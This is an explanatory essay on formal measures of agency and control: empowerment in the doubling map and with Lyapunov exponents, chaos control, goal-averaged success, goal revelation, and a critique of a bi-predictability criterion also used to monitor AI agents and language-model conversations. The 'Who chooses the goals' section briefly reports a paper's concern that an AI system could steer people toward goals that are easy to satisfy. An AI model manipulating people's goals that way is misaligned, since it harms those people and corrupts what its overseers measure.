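A small calculation shows how much control a person has over a chaotic process. Suppose that, before the doubling map starts, we can add a nudge $a$ of between 0 and $2^{-10}$ (about 0.001) to the starting number $x_0$. Ten steps later, the state is

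$$x_{10}=\left(2^{10}x_0+2^{10}a\right)\bmod 1.$$

As $a$ runs from 0 to $2^{-10}$, the term $2^{10}a$ runs from 0 to 1, so for every state there is a nudge that leads to it. For example, 0.1 leads to 0.4 after ten steps without a nudge. To get 0.9 instead, we need $2^{10}a=0.5$, which makes the nudge about 0.00049.

To find this nudge, we had to know the starting number exactly. Suppose we know only that it lies in an interval of width $2^{-14}$. Ten doublings stretch this interval to a width of $2^{-4}$, or one sixteenth of the whole range. Whichever nudge we choose, the outcome could be anywhere in an interval of that width. The range holds 16 such intervals, so we can choose between 16 outcomes, which is 4 bits of control. If we know the starting number only to within $2^{-10}$, our uncertainty fills the whole range after ten steps. Every nudge then gives the same spread of outcomes,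 and we have 0 bits of control. In both cases, the reachable set still contains every state.

Chaos stretches the effects of the nudges and our uncertainty about the starting state by the same factor. The range of nudges was 16 times as wide as our uncertainty at the start, and the range of their effects is still 16 times as wide ten steps later. Control therefore depends on this ratio. After ten steps, the effects already cover the whole range of states and can't spread any further, while our uncertainty keeps doubling.

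The next table compares this control with empowerment computed from the exact starting state. The figures are rounded and are for a sensor that reads the first ten binary digits of the outcome.

| Steps after the nudge | Part of the range the nudges cover | Part our ignorance covers, with the start known to $2^{-14}$ | Control we actually have | Empowerment from the exact start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
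| 2 | 1/256 | 1/4,096 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 4 | 1/64 | 1/1,024 | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| 10 | All | 1/16 | 4 bits | 10 bits |
| 12 | All | 1/4 | 2 bits | 10 bits |
| 14 | All | All | 0 bits | 10 bits |

For the first few steps, chaos does help, because it magnifies small nudges until the sensor can distinguish their effects. After that, empowerment keeps rising although we gain no more control, and it stays at its maximum while our control falls to zero. If the process had left each number unchanged, the same nudges would have stayed at or below the limit of what the sensor can register, and empowerment would have been at most 1 bit. Replacing a static world with a chaotic one raises the score to 10 bits, as we would expect from the objection about gaming.

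The formula goes wrong because it takes the starting state as given. Jung and colleagues define the empowerment of a state this way, choosing the best distribution over actions separately for each exact state. This is harmless on a grid, where the robot can see which cell it occupies, but in the chaotic case it assumes we know the exact starting number when we don't. Someone who learned that number afterwards could work out from the outcome which nudge we had made, but that is too late to help us choose one.

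We could instead compute empowerment from what the agent knows when it acts, which would give 4 bits rather than 10 at the tenth step. This corrects the score for the three stars but does not help with the cube. The beginner already sees the cube's complete state, and each sequence of turns has exactly one result, so the corrected score is still 65 bits. To distinguish the beginner from the champion, we would have to ask each of them to produce a particular state and see whether they could.

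### Sensitivity and Lyapunov exponents

The doubling map is a special case of a connection that *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) works out for systems in general. The paper considers an agent that can give a system only weak pushes, so the effect on the later state is roughly proportional to the push. A matrix can therefore record how sensitive each part of the later state is to each push. Its entries come from multiplying together the amounts by which the system stretches small differences at each step between the push and the outcome.

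If the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell-shaped distribution, empowerment then has a standard formula:

$$\mathcal{C}=\max_{\sigma_i\ge 0,\;\sum_i\sigma_i=P}\;\frac12\sum_i\ln\left(1+\rho_i\sigma_i\right).$$

$P$ is the total power available for pushing, and $\sigma_i$ is the part that the agent puts into direction $i$. $\rho_i$ comes from the sensitivity matrix and measures how strongly the system amplifies pushes in that direction. The best policy puts most of the power where amplification is greatest and may put none where it is weak. So under this formula, an agent has high empowerment in states where small pushes have large effects.

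Lyapunov exponents measure this kind of amplification over long times. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference $\delta_0$ between two starting states grows on average as

$$|\delta_t|\approx e^{\lambda t}|\delta_0|,$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. In the doubling map, $\lambda=\ln 2$, because differences double at every step. Tiomkin and colleagues define "control Lyapunov exponents", which count only the growth of differences that the agent's own pushes can create. They obtain these exponents as a special case of a generalised empowerment, with a single push and an outcome far in the future. Another special case is a "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing, in which the agent chooses one push and we look at the whole path that follows. This version has the action variable that Wissner-Gross and Freer's formula lacked, and it disregards variation that the agent can't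 control.

Noise affects empowerment differently depending on where it enters. Suppose there is just one direction, the pushes have variance $P$, and random disturbances of variance $W$ strike the system at the same moment as the push. At the end, a sensor reads the state with an error of variance $N$. The empowerment in bits is then

$$\mathcal{C}(t)=\frac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{e^{2\lambda t}P}{e^{2\lambda t}W+N}\right).$$

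If only the sensor is noisy ($W=0$), empowerment grows without limit, because the system eventually magnifies any push enough for even a poor sensor to detect it. If the process itself is noisy, the system magnifies the disturbances as much as the push, and empowerment cannot exceed $\frac12\log_2(1+P/W)$. With pushes typically 16 times as large as the disturbances, the limit is about 4 bits, much as in the doubling map. Uncertainty about the starting state would also count toward $W$, because it too is present from the start and grows with the push, but it is left out because empowerment is defined for an exactly known starting state.

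The noise that Jung and colleagues add to their simulations can represent either imprecise actions or imprecise sensors. The choice matters little in a system that barely amplifies small differences. In a chaotic system, imprecise actions limit how high empowerment can rise, while imprecise sensors only delay the rise.

Tiomkin and colleagues point out that process noise is amplified just as the control signal is, and conclude that comparing states requires including observation noise. In the one-dimensional formula, setting $N$ to zero makes the amplification cancel out, so every state gets the same score. Differences in score between states therefore largely reflect sensitivity.

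One test of empowerment maximization used a hanging pendulum with a weak motor. At each moment, the controller chose the torque that would most increase its empowerment, looking half a second ahead. It drove the pendulum at full torque for about 13 seconds, until the pendulum had enough energy to reach the top, and then held it there with very small torques, though it received no reward for doing so. The upright position has the highest empowerment because a slight push makes the biggest difference there, whether it comes from the motor or a draught. The controller could balance the pendulum because it had the equations of motion and chose each torque from the current state. Without that knowledge, the upright position would have been the hardest to hold.

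### Steering with small nudges

Chaotic systems can be easy to steer. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed that small, well-timed changes to one adjustable parameter can turn chaotic motion into any of a large number of repeating motions. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many periodic orbits, all of them unstable, so it passes near them but never settles. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) describes the method as finding some of the shorter orbits, choosing one, and designing small parameter changes that keep the system on it. Small changes can have large effects because of the same sensitivity that makes the system hard to predict. If the system had already settled into a stable orbit, the same changes could only shift that orbit slightly.

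We can try the idea on the doubling map, where 1/3 leads to 2/3 and 2/3 leads back to 1/3. If the state is slightly off this orbit, the error doubles at every step. Suppose we can read the state at each step to within an interval of width $2^{-14}$ and nudge it by up to $2^{-11}$ in either direction. We estimate the error from each reading and subtract it, which leaves an error of at most $2^{-15}$. This doubles to at most $2^{-14}$ before the next reading. The state therefore stays within $2^{-14}$ of the orbit as long as we keep correcting it, and no nudge needs to be larger than $2^{-13}$. With a single nudge at the start and no later readings, we would lose all control after 14 steps.

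Feedback also improves our aim. With one reading and one nudge, we could choose between 16 outcomes ten steps later. If we take a new reading and make a small correction at every step, we can arrive within $2^{-14}$ of any target, enough to distinguish about 8,000 outcomes, or 13 bits. A sequence of nudges fixed in advance could not do this, because our initial uncertainty about the state would grow just as before. Each new reading has to provide at least one bit, because the doubling adds one bit of uncertainty at every step.

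With the method of Ott and colleagues, one has to wait for the system to wander close to the chosen orbit before small nudges can hold it there. They name the length of this wait and the effect of noise as important issues, and *Control Principles of Complex Networks* notes frequent reports of slow convergence. In our example, the wait would average about a thousand steps, while aiming for the orbit from the start, as in the ten-step calculation, would take ten.

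Physicists call this kind of aiming "targeting". Nathan (2018), in *Targeting and control in simple dynamical systems*, describes an algorithm that can bring the logistic map and the Hénon map, two standard examples of chaos, to any desired point, not just a fixed point. Other chaotic systems may not allow this. According to *Targetability of chaotic sets with small parameter perturbations* (2010), researchers had published many papers on how to steer chaotic systems but had seldom studied which ones small nudges can steer.

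Experimenters soon used the 1990 method outside simulations, to switch a physical system between two unstable orbits at will. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) covers a case closer to the three stars, keeping a spacecraft in orbit near L5, a point that forms an equilateral triangle with the Earth and the Moon. According to the paper, the method has succeeded on turbulent fluids, oscillating chemical reactions and electronic circuits because it needs no detailed model of the system, only some information about a Poincaré section, a record of where the system's path crosses a chosen surface.

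### How much understanding control requires

The person pushing the stars lacks control at least partly because they lack understanding. In the doubling map, a person who knows the rule and keeps taking readings can choose between thousands of outcomes, while a person who makes the same nudges without knowing their effects can't choose between any. Both have the same reachable set, so a large reachable set isn't sufficient even for control, let alone for agency.

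But understanding the process is not enough for control either. Someone who knows the doubling rule perfectly, but knows the starting number only to within $2^{-10}$ and gets no later readings, has no control over the state ten steps on. The beginner with the Rubik's cube may know exactly what each turn does and see every sticker, and still not be able to work out which turns to make. A system needs information about the present state, some model of what its actions do, and a way to use both to choose an action in time. A person trying to control the three stars could lack any of these.

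The model can also be very simple. Near the chosen orbit, a controller of the kind that Ott and colleagues proposed can adjust the parameter by a fixed multiple of the measured error. An engineer has to learn from recorded data how the system moves near the orbit and how the parameter affects that motion, but the finished device may contain little more than the resulting number. It would be odd to say that such a device understands chaos, since it corrects errors as a thermostat does and maintains an orbit that the engineer chose.

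Skilful control therefore doesn't show that the controller understands what it controls or has a goal of its own. It does show that the system's actions depend on the present state in a way that leads to a particular outcome, which the count doesn't measure. Two spacecraft near L5 with identical thrusters would have identical reachable sets, like the three robots on the grid, but a spacecraft would stay in its orbit only if it corrected its course after every measurement.

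## Reaching a chosen state on purpose

The obvious fix is to name a target first and then test whether the system reaches it. Given a picture of a Rubik's cube arrangement, a champion will nearly always reproduce it and a beginner almost never will, even though the same arrangements are reachable for both.

One target is not enough, because a rock passes if we happen to ask it to stay where it is. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* therefore averages over many targets. It also gives partial credit, since ending up near a target may be almost as good as hitting it. Each target becomes a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent's score is how well it does on average when it tries to make that number high:

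$$\sum_U p(U)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,U \mid \text{the agent tries to maximise } U\,\big].$$

Here $p(U)$ is the probability that $U$ will turn out to be the agent's goal.

Turner's measure of power also averages over goals, but it assumes optimal play, so the beginner and the champion get the same score. This formula depends on what each of them would actually achieve. It also works for chaotic systems. In the doubling map, someone who knows the starting number precisely enough can always hit a chosen sixteenth of the range, while someone whose knowledge is too coarse to give any control hits it one time in sixteen.

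We also no longer have to decide what counts as a pendulum's action. Suppose we name $N$ targets, no two of which can be reached together. If a system behaves the same way whichever one we name, its chances of reaching them add up to at most 1, so its average success rate is at most $1/N$. A rock and both pendulums can't do better than that, because naming a target doesn't affect them. Any system that does better must be responding to which target we name.

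The 2023 paper connects its measure with retargetability, which is how easily we can redirect a system from one goal to another. It describes people as more "agentic/empowered" the more goals they can pursue competently. This wording treats agency and empowerment as the same thing, which anyone proposing a criterion for agency would have to justify.

### Options nobody wants

Averaging over goals also solves the problem of the sand in the desert. If a person can put each of a thousand grains in one of two places, that alone gives them 1,000 bits of empowerment, compared with about 65 for the Rubik's cube. But the new score doesn't change if nobody's goals depend on where the grains lie. In the paper's harsher example, someone offers you a million new ways to make yourself suffer. This adds to the states you can reach, but you never intended to reach the new ones.

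Its main illustration comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so some pushes can't be undone. In one layout, a person can't get a box to any useful place alone. A helper has five steps to push the box either up into a big room or right into a corridor. The person could later move the box to any of eight squares in the room, but to only two or three in the corridor. A helper that counts states therefore chooses the room, which scores 3 bits, over the corridor, which scores at most 1.6. But the person wants the box on squares in the corridor, which it can never reach from the room. If all the plausible goals involve those squares, the room scores zero.

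Counting the positions that can still be reached can be useful in Sokoban. *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, used empowerment to have a program value positions in Sokoban and Pac-Man without giving it the goal. This makes sense because a box jammed in a corner loses the game and also rules out many later positions. Counting is a poor guide when the positions with the most options aren't the ones anyone wants.

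The new score differs from a compromise between the possible goals. In another version of the game, a box belongs on a yellow, green or blue target, but the player sees the box's colour only after two steps. If the colours are equally likely, pushing the box straight to the yellow target is right one time in three. Waiting two steps before pushing is right every time, and a small trained agent learned to wait. Keeping options open helps only if we expect to find out later which goal we want. A player who expected never to learn the colour might as well maximise the average of the three utility functions straight away.

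### Influence, revelation and attainment

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* precisely distinguishes having influence from getting what you want. It considers a robot that assists a human without knowing the human's goal, and compares three measures of how much power the human has.

One is empowerment, in the version that measures influence on the whole path. Another is individual power, which Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham derived from a list of axioms. For each goal $g$, let $C(g)$ be the probability that the human would attain it if they pursued it (leaving out the discount for delay). Individual power is then

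$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g C(g)^{\zeta}.$$

Heitzig and Potham set the exponent $\zeta$ above 1, which rewards reliability. With $\zeta=2$, a goal that the human is certain to attain adds 1 to the sum, while two goals that they each have a 1/2 probability of attaining add only 1/4 each.

The remaining measure, goal revelation, is the mutual information $I(G;\xi\mid s)$ between the human's goal $G$ and the path $\xi$ that events take. It measures how much an observer who sees the path learns about what the human was after. The main theorem puts the three in order:

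$$B(s)\;\le\; I(G;\xi\mid s)\;\le\; I(A\to\xi\mid s)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}(s).$$

$B(s)$ is a lower bound that rises with individual power. $I(A\to\xi\mid s)$ is directed information, the amount of information that the human's actions carry into the path under their actual behaviour.

The lower bound follows from considering an observer who guesses the goal from which goal was achieved. This guess is usually right if no path satisfies two goals and the human usually achieves the goal they pursue. Fano's inequality then limits how uncertain the observer can remain about the goal. The next inequality holds because the goal can affect the path only through the human's actions. The last holds because empowerment is a maximum over all ways of behaving, and pursuing one's goals is one of them.

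None of the inequalities holds in reverse. In the paper's example, the human wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. There is also a board of seven switches unrelated to the rooms. If the robot connects the human's controls to the board, the human can flip one switch or wait at each step, which gives $8^3=512$ paths, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the doors stay shut. If the robot connects the controls to the doors, the human can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay outside. That gives only 13 paths, or 3.70 bits, but the human always gets into the room they want.

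Suppose the door buttons are mislabelled, so that each opens some other door, and the human keeps pressing the button labelled with the room they want. An observer who knows the wiring can still work out the goal from the path, so revelation stays the same, but the human never attains the goal. The paper proves this for any such relabelling.

| What the human's controls operate | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the chosen goal |
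|---|---|---|---|
| Seven switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Four doors, correctly labelled | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| Four doors, all wrongly labelled | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 0 |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the switchboard, and one that maximised revelation would have no reason to correct the labels. Only the last column identifies the arrangement the human would want.

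These are designed examples, so the paper also reports results for 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Every outcome was a possible goal and every label was correct, which should have helped the measures agree. Empowerment and revelation still gave the same best state only 57.8% of the time.

The paper also gives a way to estimate revelation from records of behaviour, by comparing how often people reach their intended goal with how often they would reach it by chance. Suppose the human always ends up in one of the four rooms, and nine times in ten it is the intended one. The chance rate is one in four, so the formula gives a lower bound of 1.37 bits of revelation. If the human did no better than chance, the lower bound would be zero.

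### Empowerment that earns nothing

Salge and colleagues had suggested that empowerment prepares an agent for a wide range of tasks. Ji and colleagues prove a limited version of this. They give every state a random reward, drawn independently from a bell-shaped distribution with mean zero and the same spread everywhere. An agent that has already learned a set of skills sees the rewards and picks the best skill. Its expected reward $J$ then satisfies

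$$J(s_0)\;\ge\;\frac{I(Z;S_+\mid s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad c\approx 0.8,$$

where $I(Z;S_+\mid s_0)$ is the information, in nats, that the choice of skill $Z$ carries into the future state $S_+$. For the most informative set of skills, this is the potential empowerment. The guarantee is therefore roughly half of it.

The guarantee can be very loose. At the centre of our five-by-five grid, two-step empowerment is 2.56 nats, so the inequality guarantees an expected reward of at least about 1.3. With rewards scaled as in the theorem (a standard deviation of 5 for each of the 25 cells), the best of the 13 reachable cells has an average reward of about 8.3. Ji and colleagues also found in small simulations that the bound loosens as the number of skills grows.

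We also can't tell from a lower bound which of two positions is better. In one of their examples, an agent can reliably reach either of two places from one position, while from another it can aim for any of three but often lands in the wrong one. Empowerment is higher at the first position, but average reward is higher at the second.

When states are continuous, the gap between empowerment and the ability to earn reward can be arbitrarily wide. A robot that can put the tip of a pen at any of a million distinguishable positions, all within a millimetre of one another, has about 20 bits of empowerment. But if the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, the rewards at the best and worst positions differ by at most a thousandth of a unit. Ji and colleagues prove the general version, in which empowerment grows without limit while the ability to earn a smoothly varying reward shrinks towards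 zero.

They also prove that this can happen in a discrete world if some parts of it matter more than others. An agent may have any amount of control over things that don't affect the reward and still have almost none over the things that do. The switchboard is an example. So the guarantee depends on rewards being spread evenly over the states, and for most purposes they aren't. The goal-revelation paper remarks that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies.

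### Agents with a single goal

If agency required success over many goals, a system that pursued one goal extremely well would not qualify. For example, a strong chess program playing against a casual opponent brings about only the endings in which it wins, and the better it plays, the fewer endings are likely.

Suppose the target we name can be a win, a draw or a loss, with equal weight on each. The chess program wins whichever target we name, so it succeeds one time in three. A program that moves at random and always loses also succeeds one time in three. Goal revelation is zero for both, because neither behaves differently when we name a different target. The new measure therefore gives a skilled player with a fixed goal the same score as a system with no goal, which is a false negative if the chess program is even minimally an agent.

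The original count doesn't have this error. The program has many legal moves that would lose the game, so its reachable set includes positions in which it loses, even though it will never enter them.

One reply is to separate the goal from the mechanism that pursues it. A typical chess program has an evaluation function, which scores positions, and a search, which looks for moves that lead to high scores. If we reverse the sign of every score and leave the search unchanged, the program will look for ways to lose. The program as a whole pursues only one kind of ending, but its search could pursue others, so perhaps we should apply the measure to the search.

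This works when we can find the part that holds the goal. A thermostat has a dial, and a spacecraft may store its target orbit as a few numbers. It's harder with a bacterium, because its receptors, internal signals and flagellar motors together make it drift towards food, and no single part obviously holds the goal. We might alter its receptors so that it moved towards a different chemical, but it's unclear whether we would have changed its goal or what it senses.

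We also need to limit how much we may replace. A car can reach almost any address if we can change the driver, but we learn very little about the car from this. On the grid, naming one of the 25 cells as a destination takes 4.64 bits. A table that says which of the five moves to make on each cell takes about 58 bits, and a robot that can't find routes could reach any destination by following one. Replacing a part therefore tests whether the rest of the system can find the way only if the new part contains just the destination, because to supply the table we would have to find the way ourselves.

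A looser version would allow retraining and count every goal the system could learn to achieve if rewarded. The training process would then be partly responsible for the result, much as the thermostat's designers are when we count them as part of the system. A bacterium that can't learn new goals would still fail, and so would a chess program that nobody can retrain.

So success over many goals isn't necessary for agency unless we redescribe the system generously. A large reachable set isn't necessary either, since someone with locked-in syndrome can bring about few states directly and is still an agent. Agency does seem to require that, in at least some circumstances, what the system does affects whether its goal comes about, and two reachable states are enough for that.

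### Who chooses the goals

The average also depends on $p(U)$, and *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* says that it leaves "uncomfortably open" who chooses the goal and how. It recommends a wide range of goals with fairly even weights, perhaps collected from everyone willing to submit one. It also notes that people may misreport what they want, and that an AI system could steer people towards adopting goals that are easy to satisfy. One safeguard it suggests is limiting how fast the distribution may change, for instance to a certain number of bits per year.

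Even if we weight all goals equally, the result depends on how we list them. In the example with the rooms and the switches, suppose we add every pattern of the seven switches except the starting one as a separate goal. There are now 131 goals, 127 of which concern the switchboard. In three steps, a human connected to the switchboard can make 63 of the patterns, a success rate of 48%. A human connected to the doors can reach only the four original goals, or 3%. The switchboard again scores higher, because the irrelevant options now count as goals. We can exclude them only if we already know what matters to the human.

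It can also be unclear whose success we are measuring. A person scores higher when they can tell a capable helper where to put a box than when they have to push it alone, even though their own skill is the same. The 2023 paper notes that it can be hard to distinguish humans achieving their goals from the world reaching those goals in some other way, and raises the question of whether the difference matters. It may not matter for measuring how well people's wishes come true, but it does for a criterion of agency, because we want to know which system is the agent.

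A lift in a building with 25 floors almost always takes its passengers to the floor they choose, so its average success across floors is close to perfect. A cat ignores almost every request we make and scores near chance. If average success measured agency, the lift would have more of it than the cat. But the lift only has a capability that other people can direct, and it does nothing until somebody presses a button. The cat has its own aims, which our list of goals mostly left out. To score it fairly, we would have to weight the goals by how likely the cat is to have them, which would require a way to tell from its behaviour what it is trying to do.

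## Choice, effect and predictability, tested on a double pendulum

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to recognise an agent without a list of goals, using only a record of what it sensed, what it did and what happened next. The paper tests this criterion on systems including a double pendulum. Three of its five authors work at Semarx Research, and it presents the company's method for monitoring AI systems, the Information Digital Twin, which relies on the same quantities as the criterion.

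### Choice, effect and asymmetry

Let $S$ be the state that the system senses, $A$ its action and $S'$ the state that follows. To be an agent, a system must have choice, meaning that the state does not fully determine the action. It must also have an effect, meaning that the action helps to predict the next state even for someone who already knows the present one:

$$H(A\mid S)>0,\qquad I(A;S'\mid S)>0.$$

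The remaining condition compares predicting forwards with inferring backwards. Forward uncertainty $H_f$ is what we still don't know about the outcome once we know the state and the action. Backward uncertainty $H_b$ is what we still don't know about the state and the action once we know the outcome:

$$H_f=H(S'\mid S,A),\qquad H_b=H(S,A\mid S'),\qquad \Delta H=H_f-H_b.$$

An agent must have a nonzero asymmetry $\Delta H$. On the five-by-five grid, for example, a robot's cell and move determine where it ends up. But if we find it in a corner, it may have moved there, stayed there or bumped against a wall, so backward uncertainty is greater than forward uncertainty.

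Hafez and colleagues describe asymmetry as a sign that something is intervening in the process. The abstract of another version of *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* defines agency as the capacity to choose actions that affect outcomes, with no mention of asymmetry.

The effect condition is close to effective empowerment, since it measures the information that actions actually carry into the next state. But the formula can be computed from a record without any interventions, so if $S$ leaves out air pressure, a barometer's needle would count as having an effect on the rain.

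### The shared fraction and its ceiling

The same paper introduces a quantity called bi-predictability, $P$. It is the information that the state and action share with the outcome, as a fraction of the total entropy of all three:

$$P=\frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}.$$

$P$ can never exceed one half. Mutual information is at most the entropy of either side, so the numerator is at most $H(S')$ and at most $H(S,A)$, which is itself at most $H(S)+H(A)$. The numerator is therefore at most the smaller of $H(S')$ and $H(S)+H(A)$. The denominator is their sum, and the smaller of two numbers is never more than half their sum.

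$P$ reaches its ceiling only if the state and action determine the outcome and the outcome determines the state and action. Hafez and colleagues argue that a passive physical system can come close to this, but that in practice an agent can't, because its actions add uncertainty. In the companion paper *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) call this shortfall the informational cost of agency. They predict that passive systems will have a $P$ near one half and an asymmetry near zero, while agents will have a lower $P$ and a clear asymmetry. They treat a low $P$ as the signature of agency, though $P$ isn't one of the conditions for it.

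### Pendulums, cheetahs and conversations

For the passive case, Hafez and colleagues simulated two batches of 300 double pendulums, with random starting positions and equal and unequal weights. They recorded both angles and both speeds a thousand times per simulated second, sorted each variable into 16 bins and estimated the entropies over windows of 300 readings. There was no action variable, so $P$ was $I(S;S')$ divided by $H(S)+H(S')$.

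In the first batch, $P$ averaged 0.476 and ranged from 0.473 to 0.481. For the second, the paper lists a mean of 0.4729, which is impossible because it is below the listed minimum of 0.4757. The two numbers look transposed, although 0.4729 also appears as the mean in the paper's table on chaos. Either way, $P$ was about 0.47 to 0.48. Forward and backward uncertainty averaged 0.173 bits each in the first batch and 0.133 bits each in the second, and the asymmetry never exceeded about 0.0006 bits.

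Hafez and colleagues conclude that chaos does not lower $P$, and they found slightly higher values in the more chaotic runs. But the Lyapunov exponents they report average −6.6 in one batch and −8.6 in the other. A negative exponent normally means that nearby motions converge, which is the opposite of chaos. The paper doesn't explain the sign, so I can't tell how many of the 600 motions were chaotic.

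In the next test, the agents controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 sensor readings and six motors. The researchers trained 21 policies with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, 11 with one and 10 with the other, then froze them. This time they used three bins per variable and grouped the variables by body part. $P$ was 0.33 ± 0.02 and the asymmetry was −0.56 ± 0.22.

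They then disturbed the runner in eight ways, such as stronger gravity or noisy sensors, over 168 trials. An alarm based on $P$, $\Delta H$, $H_f$ and $H_b$ caught 89.3% of the disturbances with a median delay of 42 windows, while an alarm based on reward caught 44.0% with a median delay of 184. The information-based alarm went off if any of its four quantities moved far enough, which also gave it more chances of a false alarm, and the companion paper includes no dedicated test for those. If the result holds up, it supports using these quantities to detect that something has changed, which they could do whether or not the monitored system is an agent.

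In the conversations, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, played a student, and Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o-mini and a preview version of Gemini Pro played its teachers. The conversations ran for 85 to 200 turns each, 4,574 in total. The state was everything said so far, the action was the student's reply, and the outcome was the teacher's next prompt. The entropies were calculated from how often each token (a word or piece of a word) occurred. Hafez and colleagues report in the companion paper that $P$ was 0.275 ± 0.029. The asymmetry was negative throughout.

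Hafez and colleagues inserted contradictions, changes of topic and irrelevant remarks into conversations, and their measures detected every one. $P$ correlated with a standard measure of textual similarity in 29 of 34 test conditions, but with another model's ratings of quality in only 15. The researchers infer that $P$ follows the structure of a conversation more than its meaning.

They conclude that the runners and the language models are agents but not intelligent. By their definition, an intelligent system must also learn, monitor how well it is coupled to its surroundings, and change what it can sense or do when the coupling weakens.

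### What the asymmetry measures

We can rewrite the asymmetry using the rule that a conditional entropy is a joint entropy minus the entropy of what we already know:

$$H_f=H(S,A,S')-H(S,A),\qquad H_b=H(S,A,S')-H(S').$$

When we subtract one from the other, the term containing all three variables cancels:

$$\Delta H=H(S')-H(S,A)=H(S')-H(S)-H(A\mid S).$$

Only that term depended on how the outcome relates to the state and action. The asymmetry therefore only compares how varied the outcomes are with how varied the states and actions are, and does not depend on that relation.

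In a steady process, the states are as varied at one step as at the next, so $H(S')=H(S)$. Without actions, the asymmetry is then exactly zero. With actions, it is

$$\Delta H=-H(A\mid S),$$

which is the choice condition with a minus sign. For steady processes, then, asymmetry adds nothing to choice, because a system meets one condition exactly when it meets the other.

We therefore can't learn anything about pendulums from the pendulum's zero asymmetry. A series of fair coin flips also has an asymmetry of zero, since each flip leaves one bit of uncertainty about the next flip and one bit about the previous one. The measurement method makes this result even harder to avoid, because within a window of 300 readings, the list of next states is the list of present states shifted by one, so the two lists share all but one of their entries. The same method would also have given a value close to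 zero for share prices or a recording of rain.

For HalfCheetah, the algebra suggests that the state left about 0.56 bits of the action undetermined. Hafez and colleagues attribute choice to the randomness in the trained policies, but some of the 0.56 bits may come from the binning. With only three bins per variable, many different states are recorded as the same state, so even a deterministic policy would seem to take different actions in the same state.

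A negative value means that backward uncertainty is greater, as the February paper states. In the companion paper, Hafez and colleagues interpret the same −0.56 as greater forward uncertainty, which contradicts their own definition.

In the conversations, the process isn't steady, because the text so far keeps growing. The formula compares one prompt with the whole conversation plus a reply. A long text normally has a more varied vocabulary than a short one, so we should expect a negative value no matter who wrote the text. A later paper on token statistics, *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026), measures a different imbalance, namely which side of an exchange fluctuates more. The same side fluctuated more in 57 of 58 conversations between a person and a language model. In 2,171 rounds of PhotoBook, a photo-matching game for two people, each side fluctuated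 more about equally often, 1,025 rounds to 1,015 with 131 ties. The paper concludes only that the collections of text differ. It doesn't claim that the imbalance reveals breakdowns, because the logs contained no breakdowns.

When a process isn't steady, asymmetry and choice can differ, but this doesn't help the criterion. The vacuum cleaner described earlier starts on the middle square and goes left or right by a coin toss. Its starting state has no entropy, while its action and its next state have one bit each. It has choice and an effect, but it fails the criterion because its asymmetry is $1-0-1=0$. Its $P$ is $1/(0+1+1)=1/2$, the upper limit that agents supposedly can't reach in practice. Marbles that roll from all over a bowl to the bottom have no actions, but their asymmetry is large because many starting points lead to one end.

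### How often we look

The pendulum's high $P$ also depends partly on the time between readings and the width of the bins. The pendulum hardly moves in a thousandth of a second, so the next reading usually falls into the same bin as the last.

The doubling map lets us work out exactly how much this matters. Suppose we read the first ten binary digits of the number, and every combination of digits is equally likely, so each reading has 10 bits of entropy. One step later, nine of the old digits remain and one new digit has appeared. The two readings share 9 bits, and their entropies add up to 20 bits, so $P$ is 0.45. After ten steps, none of the old digits remain.

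| Steps between readings | Bits shared | $P$ | Forward uncertainty | Backward uncertainty | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.45 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.35 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.30 | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 |

Every row describes the same process, and nobody acts on it. If we read it every three or four steps, its $P$ is about the same as HalfCheetah's. Likewise, a double pendulum in chaotic motion should score far below 0.47 if we read it once a minute. The pendulum test therefore shows only that $P$ is high when the time between readings is too short for chaos to separate nearby trajectories. It doesn't show that chaos leaves $P$ unaffected.

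$P$ also falls if we add a variable to the denominator. Suppose we record every pendulum reading twice and call the second copy an action. The copy provides no new information about the next state, so the numerator stays the same, but the denominator has three equal terms instead of two. $P$ therefore drops by a third, from 0.476 to 0.317. This is close to the value that Hafez and colleagues found for their trained agents, even though the pendulum still has no choice.

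More generally, the numerator can't exceed $H(S')$, so in any steady process

$$P\le\frac{H(S)}{2H(S)+H(A)}.$$

When actions are as varied as states, the limit is one third, whether or not the actions respond to the state. The companion paper, however, attributes the low value to actions that depend on what the agent observes.

Hafez and colleagues accept that bin width and window length shift the value of $P$, and that they have not yet tested by how much. But they consider the gap between their systems strong evidence, since pendulums score near one half while runners and conversations score near one third. They add that any distortion from the bins would affect both sides equally if both used the same scheme. However, the pendulum had 16 bins per variable and the runner had three, so this defence doesn't apply to their main comparison. We would also expect the same gap if the pendulum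 scored high because it had no action term and they sampled it very often.

### The kicked pendulum and the chess program

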